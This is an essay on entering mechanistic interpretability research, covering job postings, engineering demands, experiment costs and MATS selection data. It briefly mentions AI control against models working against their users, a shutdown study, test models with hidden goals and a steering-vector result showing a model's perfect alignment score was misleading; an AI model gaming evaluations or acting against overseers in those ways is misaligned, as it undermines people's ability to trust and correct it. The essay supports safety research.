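The job advert that best describes forming hypotheses from messy evidence comes from a neighbouring team. In August 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* to study whether people can monitor models through their written reasoning. The researcher has to turn an ambiguous question into an experiment, decide what the evidence supports, and follow it when results are "subtle or noisy". OpenAI also wants someone who isn't committed to a single method. The advert doesn't mention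 a degree.

### Why public research counts

Nanda compares hiring to a bet, because managers have little information and every applicant wants to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore rely on evidence that is hard to fake. In his view, the best evidence is good research that anyone can read.

Suppose 10 out of 100 applicants would make excellent researchers. If all 100 call themselves rigorous, the employer can't use that claim to choose between them. Now suppose that 6 of the 10 have published a careful project, and so have 9 of the other 90. If the employer interviews only those 15 people, 40% of them will be excellent, compared with 10% of all applicants, but the employer will miss the other four excellent applicants.

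A finished project is hard to fake because it takes weeks and requires several skills. Other people can also rerun the code or ask why the author chose a baseline. A project is also some evidence of productivity, which Nanda considers incredibly important but very hard to assess in an interview. He thinks references are mostly useless unless the manager knows the referee or understands the local culture, since many referees exaggerate. When an applicant's record is strong enough, interviews may only need to rule out serious problems and confirm that the person can write code and run experiments.

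But published research can be wrong. Nanda is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false. Employers also can't tell from a six-author paper who had the idea and who found the bug. AI agents can now run experiments and draft the write-up, so a polished paper is probably weaker evidence of its author's skill than when Nanda gave this advice.

Applicants can make their work more convincing by publishing code that runs on a fresh machine, showing randomly chosen examples, and recording which predictions they made before seeing the results. An interviewer can then ask why they made particular decisions, such as dropping a dataset. Someone who did the work themselves should remember the reasons.

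Employers also consider some things that are much easier to fake. Anthropic asks research engineer applicants on its application form why they want to work there. It says that it values the answer highly and that great answers are often 200 to 400 words long.

### Shallow and deep engineering

Nanda distinguishes two levels of engineering skill. For quick experiments, researchers need to be fluent in a Python notebook and know the common pitfalls. Those with deeper skill can also navigate a large codebase, write code others can maintain, and design complicated software. He says a lack of strong engineering skills is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising.

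That seems to conflict with the MATS data, in which software engineering had almost no association with interpretability mentors' choices. But mentors choose people for projects of a few months, often with new code and an open model, while a new employee at a large company has to work in a codebase shared with hundreds of other researchers. Nanda says deep engineering matters much more at large companies than in academic or independent research.

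Anthropic's work on SAEs shows how a simple method can become a hard engineering problem. In an earlier version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, from April 2024, Anthropic wrote that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". It had trained SAEs on a small model and now wanted to do the same with commercial ones. Strad, a recent graduate working in tech, summarises a discussion in which the team's members said that the mathematics of an SAE stayed fairly simple as the models grew, but the SAEs no longer fitted on one GPU.

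An SAE with 25,000 features for GPT-2 Small has about 38 million weights, which take up less than a tenth of a gigabyte at two bytes each. For a larger model with a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, an SAE with 4 million features has about 66 billion weights, which take up about 131 gigabytes. Training needs several times as much memory, so engineers have to split the larger SAE across many GPUs and coordinate them.

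Shuffling the training data also became difficult. Neighbouring tokens come from the same text, so an SAE that received activations in their original order might get only activations from recipes for a while. A researcher can load a small dataset into memory and shuffle it with one command, but Anthropic had petabytes of data. One petabyte would hold activations for about 60 billion tokens from a single layer of the larger model above, and it won't fit in an ordinary machine's memory. A standard solution is to send each activation to one of 10,000 files at random, then shuffle each 100-gigabyte file separately.

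According to Strad, the team redesigned its shuffling only when the old method had become a serious bottleneck. Its members stressed the importance of judging which code they would soon throw away and which they would use long enough to be worth optimising. This judgement is probably the hardest part for someone who has only written notebooks, because the right answer changes as the experiments grow.

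The engineers succeeded in that Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One member of the team wrote that the work would have been completely impossible without research engineers. The 2024 posting was still too optimistic, since later comparisons with simple probes, and with SAEs trained on random models, raised questions that researchers couldn't answer by adding more GPUs.

### From running experiments to securing the weights

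Anthropic's engineering role has become more specialised since 2024. That year, the company asked for significant software experience and also expected its engineers to design experiments and develop interpretability methods. It told applicants that it had no boundaries between engineering and research, a sentence missing from the 2026 job listings. By January 2026, Anthropic wanted five to ten or more years of experience building software and some experience contributing to empirical AI research. Its engineers still implemented and analysed experiments.

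Three months later, Anthropic had dropped the research requirement and the duty to run experiments. It now described engineering and infrastructure as a bottleneck and wanted people to help bring interpretability into safety audits of frontier models, with real deadlines. The advertised salary range stayed at $315,000 to $560,000, the same as for research scientists in January, so the company doesn't seem to treat engineering as junior to research.

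Part of that work is maintaining a system that lets researchers change a model's activations during a run. A short hook is enough for a small model. A large model is spread over many chips and may process many requests together, so the system has to apply the change to the right request on the right chips. Google DeepMind's researchers had to solve several similar infrastructure problems in highly optimised code when they first put safety measures based on a model's internals into production, but later projects can reuse their solutions.

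The infrastructure role that Anthropic advertised in August 2026 also involves security and privacy. Academics can download an open model and run any code on it, but Anthropic keeps its weights secret. Its researchers need activations, which a text-only interface doesn't return, so they have to run experimental code directly on the weights. Someone could use the same access to steal them. The new engineer would build a hardened environment for this work, manage petabytes of research data, schedule experiments across large numbers of chips, and help turn research code into dependable audits.

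In 2025, Nanda expected AI to automate shallow engineering sooner than deep engineering. Agents have since become much better at working in large codebases, and the August role includes "agentic engineering" among its tasks. Anthropic still wanted an experienced person to decide how the system should work and to take responsibility for it.

### What the guides leave out

Nanda says that his curriculum prepares people for independent research, and that most industry labs set a considerably higher engineering standard. He offers little advice on reaching it beyond working in larger codebases and programming with someone more experienced. A newcomer could follow his guide closely and still be unprepared for the engineering roles in the table.

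Employers also say more about training models than the guides do. Nanda tells beginners that they need to know how to use an SAE but not how to train one. Transluce requires fine-tuning experience and wants its pipelines to handle models of up to a trillion parameters. Google DeepMind prefers applicants who have trained large models. This experience helps a researcher build test models with hidden goals and work out how training produced an unwanted behaviour.

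Employers also put more weight on teamwork than guides do. The typical project in a guide involves one learner and perhaps a mentor, whereas Anthropic wants scientists who enjoy "team science" and engineers who prefer collaborative projects to long solo efforts. When Google DeepMind recruited for a small team that would apply interpretability to production models, it warned applicants that they would have much less autonomy than in a typical PhD and might have to do tedious engineering. About half the job would be novel research and the other half implementing existing methods.

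Nanda recommends using AI assistants at nearly every stage of learning and research, but employers almost never list this skill in the postings.

### Physicists, biologists and neuroscientists

In 2023, Olah told potential applicants that most of Anthropic's interpretability team had come from other careers, including physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering. One colleague had switched from astronomy about a year earlier, and three of the seven people on Anthropic's founding team had physics doctorates. Olah still wanted applicants to have engaged seriously with interpretability, for example by replicating a published result. The current scientist posting likewise lists a research record in any field and some interpretability work.

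Some skills from other sciences might transfer. Physicists use linear algebra constantly and are used to building simplified models and checking where they fail. Biologists and neuroscientists study systems that nobody designed, and know that damaging one part can affect another. The dead salmon study, for instance, came from neuroscience.

The hiring record is weaker evidence than it looks that skills transfer from physics, because it includes the physicists Anthropic hired but leaves out those who applied without success or switched fields and did poor work. Physics doctorates also select for mathematical ability and persistence, which might have helped the same people just as much after a degree in computer science. A better test would compare how physicists and computer scientists with equally good records do on their first interpretability projects. Nanda expects researchers from other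 fields to learn faster than complete beginners but to have to relearn some of their instincts.

Anthropic compares its work to the biology or neuroscience of neural networks, but the analogy doesn't mean that its scientists need to know any biology. Goodfire's life sciences role, however, requires a doctorate in biology or medicine, or equivalent experience. Someone who finds an unfamiliar feature in a model trained on biological data needs more than general scientific habits to judge whether it matches a known biological mechanism, is an artefact of the data, or might be a discovery.

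### Doctorates

None of the employers in the table requires a PhD. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and OpenAI and Goodfire accept research or equivalent experience in place of a PhD. These minimum requirements are a poor guide to who gets hired. A PhD is still one of the most common ways to build the research record that Anthropic wants for its scientist role, so the role may in practice favour people who have one.

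Nanda has no PhD and thinks that trying to get one would have made his career much less successful, so he admits to some bias. The best arguments he has heard for a PhD are that a student can spend years on a subject no company would fund, and can learn to set a research agenda, which is harder to learn where managers set it. But a PhD takes four to six years that someone could spend gaining direct experience in industry. The pay is generally terrible, and pressure to publish can discourage students from admitting the limitations of their work.

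He thinks the quality of supervision matters more than the choice between a university and a company. He advises applicants to talk privately to a potential supervisor's students, and to prefer a supervisor who has time for them over a famous one. He also suggests that PhD students seriously consider their other options at least every six months, since the best time to leave won't necessarily be when they finish the degree.

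## Is the field unusually open to newcomers?

Most of the employers above want people with research experience, which a newcomer has to get somewhere else. Nanda thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn on your own, and people often turn this into a broader claim that the field is unusually open. That could mean that the basics are easy to learn, that a newcomer can soon contribute, or that a newcomer can get a job. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone may learn to build steering vectors in a week without discovering anything new, or may publish a discovery and still not find paid research work.

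The argument for openness has six premises. Four mostly concern learning: useful experiments need little computing power, feedback is fast, teaching material is plentiful, and newcomers need little theory. The fifth is that there are many open problems, which give newcomers something to contribute. Only the sixth, that public work can replace credentials, bears directly on jobs.

### Nanda's timetable

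Nanda recommends that someone who already knows Python and some machine learning spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. In that month the learner codes a small transformer, tries the standard techniques on a model such as GPT-2 Small and reads a few papers. Looking things up is fine, as long as the learner can explain the core of each technique. Nanda sets a limit because academically minded beginners often spend months reading before they write any code.

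The learner spends the next two to four weeks on mini-projects of one to five days each, expecting to throw them away. At this stage it doesn't matter whether anyone has already answered a project's question. Nanda asks learners to spend at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong and what to do differently.

After that, the learner works in sprints of one or two weeks and drops the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks truly promising. Nanda doesn't want people to worry much about originality or writing for the public until this stage.

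On Nanda's timetable, a full-time learner would start original research after six to eight weeks. Someone with a job and ten free hours a week would need about 20 weeks for the basics alone, and seven or eight months to reach the same point. The timetable is based on Nanda's experience as a mentor, and nobody seems to have measured how many people can keep to it.

### What an experiment costs

GPT-2 Small runs on a laptop, so many first experiments cost nothing. A more realistic test of cost is the mood project on a newer model with 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Runpod rented one out for $0.74 an hour in August 2026, according to Hivenet's *RunPod pricing*.

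Suppose the researcher tests the mood vector at five strengths and random vectors of the same five lengths, generating 100 tokens from each of 50 neutral openings every time. That makes 500 continuations. If the GPU handles 50 at once and produces 20 tokens a second for each, the run takes 50 seconds and costs about one cent. Most of the bill comes from leaving the machine on while the researcher reads, thinks and fixes bugs. The table assumes a GPU that stays on for 40 hours a week.

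| Project | Rented GPUs | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day mini-project, 8 billion parameters | One RTX 4090 at $0.74 an hour | 40 | $30 |
| Two-week sprint, 32 billion parameters | One A100 at $1.39 an hour | 80 | $111 |
| Twelve-week project, 32 billion parameters | One H100 at $2.89 an hour | 480 | $1,387 |
| One week with a trillion-parameter model | Sixteen H200s at $4.59 an hour each | 40 | $2,938 |

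Storage and any language model that rates the outputs cost extra. Prices vary between providers. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* lists a somewhat faster version of the H100 at $3.49 an hour. A careful beginner can spend less, since Runpod's *GPU Cloud* offers billing by the second and an older 24-gigabyte card from $0.27 an hour.

The main objection is that cheap GPUs may not be available. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, providers had no on-demand capacity left in early 2026, and the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. A 40% increase would add only $12 to the cost of the five-day project, but beginners can't start it if no GPU is available.

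Still, trainees with computing budgets usually leave much of the money unspent. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, said in an early 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that each fellow had a budget of $12,000 and most came nowhere near spending it. MATS now offers $24,000, enough to rent an H100 from Runpod almost non-stop for a year. The unspent money is good evidence that research at this level seldom needs much computing power, although fellows presumably avoid projects they couldn't afford.

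Nanda gave another reason in July 2025, when he told Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that researchers can train an expensive tool such as an SAE once and then use it cheaply many times. But somebody has to pay for the training, so a newcomer on a small budget depends on the tools that other groups release.

### Fast feedback on the wrong question

A beginner can get a new plot every few minutes, so they quickly learn to run experiments. Finding out whether their explanation of a plot is true takes much longer, and experienced researchers make mistakes about this too.

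Nanda gave Wiblin an example from David Bau's research group, which had found a way to edit a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced a fact and everything that followed from it. Nanda compared the model's memory to a database. Replacing the "Paris" record with a "Rome" record would produce this behaviour, but so would keeping the "Paris" record and adding ten "Rome" records to outweigh it.

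Later work found a way to tell whether an edit had replaced a fact or only added a signal that overrides it. If someone tells the edited model that they love the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Rome". Replacing the fact shouldn't affect a question about Obama, so the edit seems to have added a signal strong enough to affect other answers. This matters for safety, because a developer might think a model had lost its knowledge of biological weapons when the knowledge was only suppressed and fairly easy to recover.

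Nanda still thinks the original study was very good work. But a beginner who repeated the edit would get an encouraging answer about Rome within minutes and see nothing to suggest asking about Obama. Quick experiments therefore help people learn the basics more than they help them make a reliable contribution. They may also keep people going. Nanda says short feedback loops motivate him, and that other fields don't always offer them.

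### Plenty of tutorials, some of them old

Nanda thinks interpretability has better teaching material and clearer entry points than some other areas of AI safety, especially newer ones such as AI control, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. He acknowledged to Wiblin that he produced much of the material himself. It also includes the free ARENA exercises.

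The objection to calling the field unusually open is that its tutorials go out of date quickly. Nanda finds that newcomers who have followed the field from a distance are often well out of date, and that many start on topics that most researchers have left. His own guide, last revised in September 2025, recommends chatbots and open models that newer ones have since overtaken, as he warned would happen. Old material does little harm to someone learning what a hook is, but it does more to someone choosing a project, because a popular tutorial can lead hundreds of people to work on the same exhausted question.

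Newcomers do need little theory to start. Nanda told Wiblin that he sometimes meets mathematically minded people who think they need a mathematics degree first. He thinks they overestimate how much clever theory went into today's models, which came mostly from simple ideas and enormous amounts of computing power. Apart from some niche cases, he has used only the few subjects he recommends to beginners.

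Meeting the low minimum may not be enough to win a place, though. Nanda adds that it helps to be smart and to reason fluently about abstract ideas, which he practised in mathematics Olympiads and a mathematics degree, though he knows excellent researchers with quite different backgrounds. But mathematics was the attribute most strongly associated with being picked by MATS's interpretability mentors, so beginners who know only the little mathematics they need may be competing with people who know a lot.

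### Open problems and closed models

The field has many unanswered questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and other institutions. Nanda also gives his applicants a long list of suggested problems.

Some good projects need no special access. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone could have done research like his team's shutdown study by talking to an open reasoning model and varying the prompts. He also suggests taking an open model that behaves badly and looking for ways to detect and fix the cause. As researchers publish more models with deliberately planted flaws, outsiders have more to study.

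A large number of open problems is weak evidence that a field is open to beginners. Physics has many too, but few people expect a newcomer to explain dark matter. In interpretability, a beginner can often find a question small enough to answer, but may not be able to tell whether the answer would matter.

Some of the most valuable questions concern models whose weights are secret. Anthropic used a steering vector to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect alignment score was misleading, and nobody outside the company could have done the same experiment. An outsider could develop the method on an open model, but couldn't test whether it worked on Sonnet 4.5 without its weights.

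### Public work in place of credentials

MATS has some unusually direct evidence on whether people can be judged by their work instead of their CVs. In summer 2026, a language model scored each application on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and MATS used the combined score to decide who went on to the mentors. The applicants included 23 of Nanda's trainees. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares those who passed this screen with those who didn't.

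| Nanda's trainees | Number | On a mentor's ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the central screen | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Failed the central screen | 14 | 8 (57%) |

Whether applicants passed the screen made no visible difference to whether a mentor wanted them. The numbers are tiny, and Nanda, who had already seen these people's research, may have done some of the ranking. Still, the result suggests that a mentor who has seen someone work may want them even if their application looks too weak.

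When a mentor hasn't seen someone work, publications are the next best evidence of their ability. MATS found that a publication record was the most consistent predictor of good mentor ratings across cohorts. Formal qualifications seem to matter less. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree and only about 15% already have a PhD.

However, the field has developed its own credentials. MATS reports that, of the kinds of reference an applicant can have, one from someone at an AI safety organisation was most strongly associated with selection. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, they most often mentioned research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Newcomers can get in without a degree, but they are still at a disadvantage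 if they know nobody in the field.

Nanda's career is weak evidence that newcomers can still rise quickly. He was leading a team at 26 with only an undergraduate degree, but he told 80,000 Hours that this was mostly luck. When he joined, the field was tiny and growing fast, so a person could become one of its most experienced members very quickly, for reasons that had little to do with ability. Someone who starts now joins hundreds of others.

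### From newcomer to conference paper

The best evidence that newcomers can soon contribute comes from Nanda, who says that people completely new to interpretability can often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months under his supervision at MATS. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open* reports that all his recent trainees had published as joint first authors at a leading machine-learning conference. Five of the eight in the summer 2025 cohort had arrived with minimal interpretability experience.

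But he had already watched them do research. After the application task described earlier, he takes about 32 people into a five-week online programme, which ends with two weeks of full-time research in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects go on to 12 weeks of paid work in Berkeley. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a first round of the same size for the following year. Someone "new to interpretability" can also have years of experience in another kind of machine learning.

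The trainees then get help with what beginners find hardest. Each pair meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week, and he helps them choose a problem, design experiments, think of other explanations and recognise when to give up. He describes this as lending them his research taste, which is slow to acquire but quick to use. Many stay for another 3 to 12 months, partly to finish the paper, so "a few months" can be an underestimate.

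People outside the final eight also succeeded. Nanda helped 8 to 10 people who hadn't advanced in the summer 2025 round turn their two-week projects into papers, though they too had passed the first selection.

MATS fellows in general seem to publish less. In MATS's alumni survey, 35 of 106 respondents (33%) reported a paper at a top conference. The true figure is probably higher, because recent fellows had had little time to publish and MATS counted a missing answer as a no. The gap could be due to Nanda's supervision, his selection or the speed of interpretability experiments. MATS's results show only that a carefully chosen newcomer with an expert's help can contribute quickly. To find out what an ordinary newcomer can do, we would have to follow people who had finished ARENA and had no mentor.

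### Getting into MATS, and what happens afterwards

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. The program has since grown a great deal, but applications have grown faster. The application counts below come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the mentor and fellow counts come from its *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
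|---|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | 1,454 | 2,210 | +52% |
| Mentors | 57 | 100 | +75% |
| Fellows | 98 | 120 | +22% |
| Fellows per 100 completed applications | 6.7 | 5.4 | |

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts the number of 2026 applicants at 2,203 after removing duplicates. Mentors saw 804 of them and put 189 on their ranked lists, and 126 (5.7%) received an offer. These figures cover all kinds of AI safety research. MATS advertises an acceptance rate of 4–7% and says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times.

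Those who get in usually stay in the field. In its advertisement for autumn 2026, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. By November, it reported 75% for everyone who had graduated before 2026. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that an earlier count of 80% included independent researchers on grants, so not all of these people have an employer.

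These results are impressive, but MATS picks the most promising 6% of applicants, most of whom should be expected to do well. Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed would give a fairer estimate of what the programme adds. The figures also leave out the other 94%, whose outcomes are a better guide to a typical newcomer's chances.

Kidd's account of the job market is less encouraging. Some safety teams were doubling or tripling in size each year, and employers had money but couldn't find enough people who met their standard. Every new employee takes up a manager's time, and at one company one manager was responsible for 18 people. Employers therefore wanted people who could soon lead projects. Many who had done what Kidd called moderate reskilling couldn't get hired. Large companies also expect strong engineering skills for interpretability jobs, which makes those jobs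 even harder to get.

Kidd also estimated that the AI safety field was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40–70%. If applications grew by 50% a year and jobs grew as fast as the field, there would be 73% more applications per job after three years.

### Crowding, and too few mentors

Nanda told Wiblin that he expected interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other areas of AI safety, because it is a bit of a nerd snipe (a puzzle so absorbing that technical people find it hard to leave alone) and has better teaching material. Neither reason concerns how much good another interpretability researcher would do. MATS had reached a similar view by 2024, when it planned to move its research away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

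MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* lets readers compare areas in summer 2026. A stream is a mentor or a team of mentors who choose their own fellows. The table leaves out Nanda, and one person could apply in several areas.

| Area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | On a ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
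| AI control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

Streams in all three areas ranked about five people each, so interpretability applicants did worse mainly because there were more of them per stream. The differences in the last column are small and could be partly due to chance. The figures provide no evidence that interpretability was easier to enter than evaluations or control.

The only comparison with theory and governance comes from MATS, and it is rough. Of the applicants who expressed an interest in empirical work, which includes most interpretability, 6.4% received an offer, compared with 5.4% for technical governance, 5.2% for theory and 3.8% for policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks, so someone who chose both empirical work and theory and got an offer counts in both figures. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody was hiring people who want to invent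 new research directions from theory, since those who are good at it already have jobs or run their own organisations.

Nanda told Wiblin that he wants more talented people in every area of AI safety, including interpretability. He thinks people worry too much about which area is most neglected and forget that researchers aren't interchangeable. He believes he would be much less effective elsewhere, because interpretability suits the way he thinks. But he advises people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected area.

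A newcomer who chooses interpretability needs a mentor more than a GPU, and mentors have little time. If Nanda supervises eight people in pairs, the weekly meetings alone take six hours. Mentors may also prefer people who already work quickly. Conmy, a former trainee of Nanda's who now mentors others, says in MATS's *Arthur Conmy* that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to carry one out fast.

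A lack of volunteers only partly explains the shortage. In 2025, 115 prospective mentors applied to MATS and 57 took part, and the following year the number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows. MATS also has to judge who would be a good mentor, and to pay for and house every fellow. Some researchers outside the programme may well have time to help. Nanda advised listeners of 80,000 Hours to write to the first author of a paper, or to someone who joined a team in the last six months, instead of the famous person in charge. Junior researchers get fewer emails and can often still give beginners useful advice.

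### Whether AI helps beginners or takes their work

In 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models were poor at expert work in most fields but fairly good at junior work, and so were very useful to anyone trying to enter a new field. He said newcomers gained more than experts because they could get an explanation of exactly what they needed to know without a long search.

But a tool that does junior work also lets a senior researcher manage without a junior one. Many of the tasks now easiest to give an AI agent, such as writing hooks and screening features, were natural first tasks for a newcomer.

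Kidd expects AI to lower the technical skill people need to contribute. In early 2026 most safety employers still mainly wanted researchers who could design and run experiments, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that people who can manage others would probably be in greatest demand within a year or two. He also advised researchers to learn to manage AI systems. A beginner working alone can practise this, but will find it hard to get experience of managing people.

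AI seems clearly helpful for learning the basics, provided the learner doesn't let it do the exercises. Its effect on a newcomer's chances of getting into a program such as MATS is less clear, because the other applicants have the same tools. Even if AI had doubled the output of everyone who applied to MATS in 2026, MATS would still have made 126 offers. AI also makes simple projects and polished papers weaker evidence of their authors' skill.

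Selection is starting to reflect this. Nanda lets applicants use any AI tools they like and judges what they produce. MATS now uses standardised assessments of research taste as well as technical skill for its empirical track. That favours people who can tell good experiments from bad ones, a skill beginners have usually learned by running many bad experiments.
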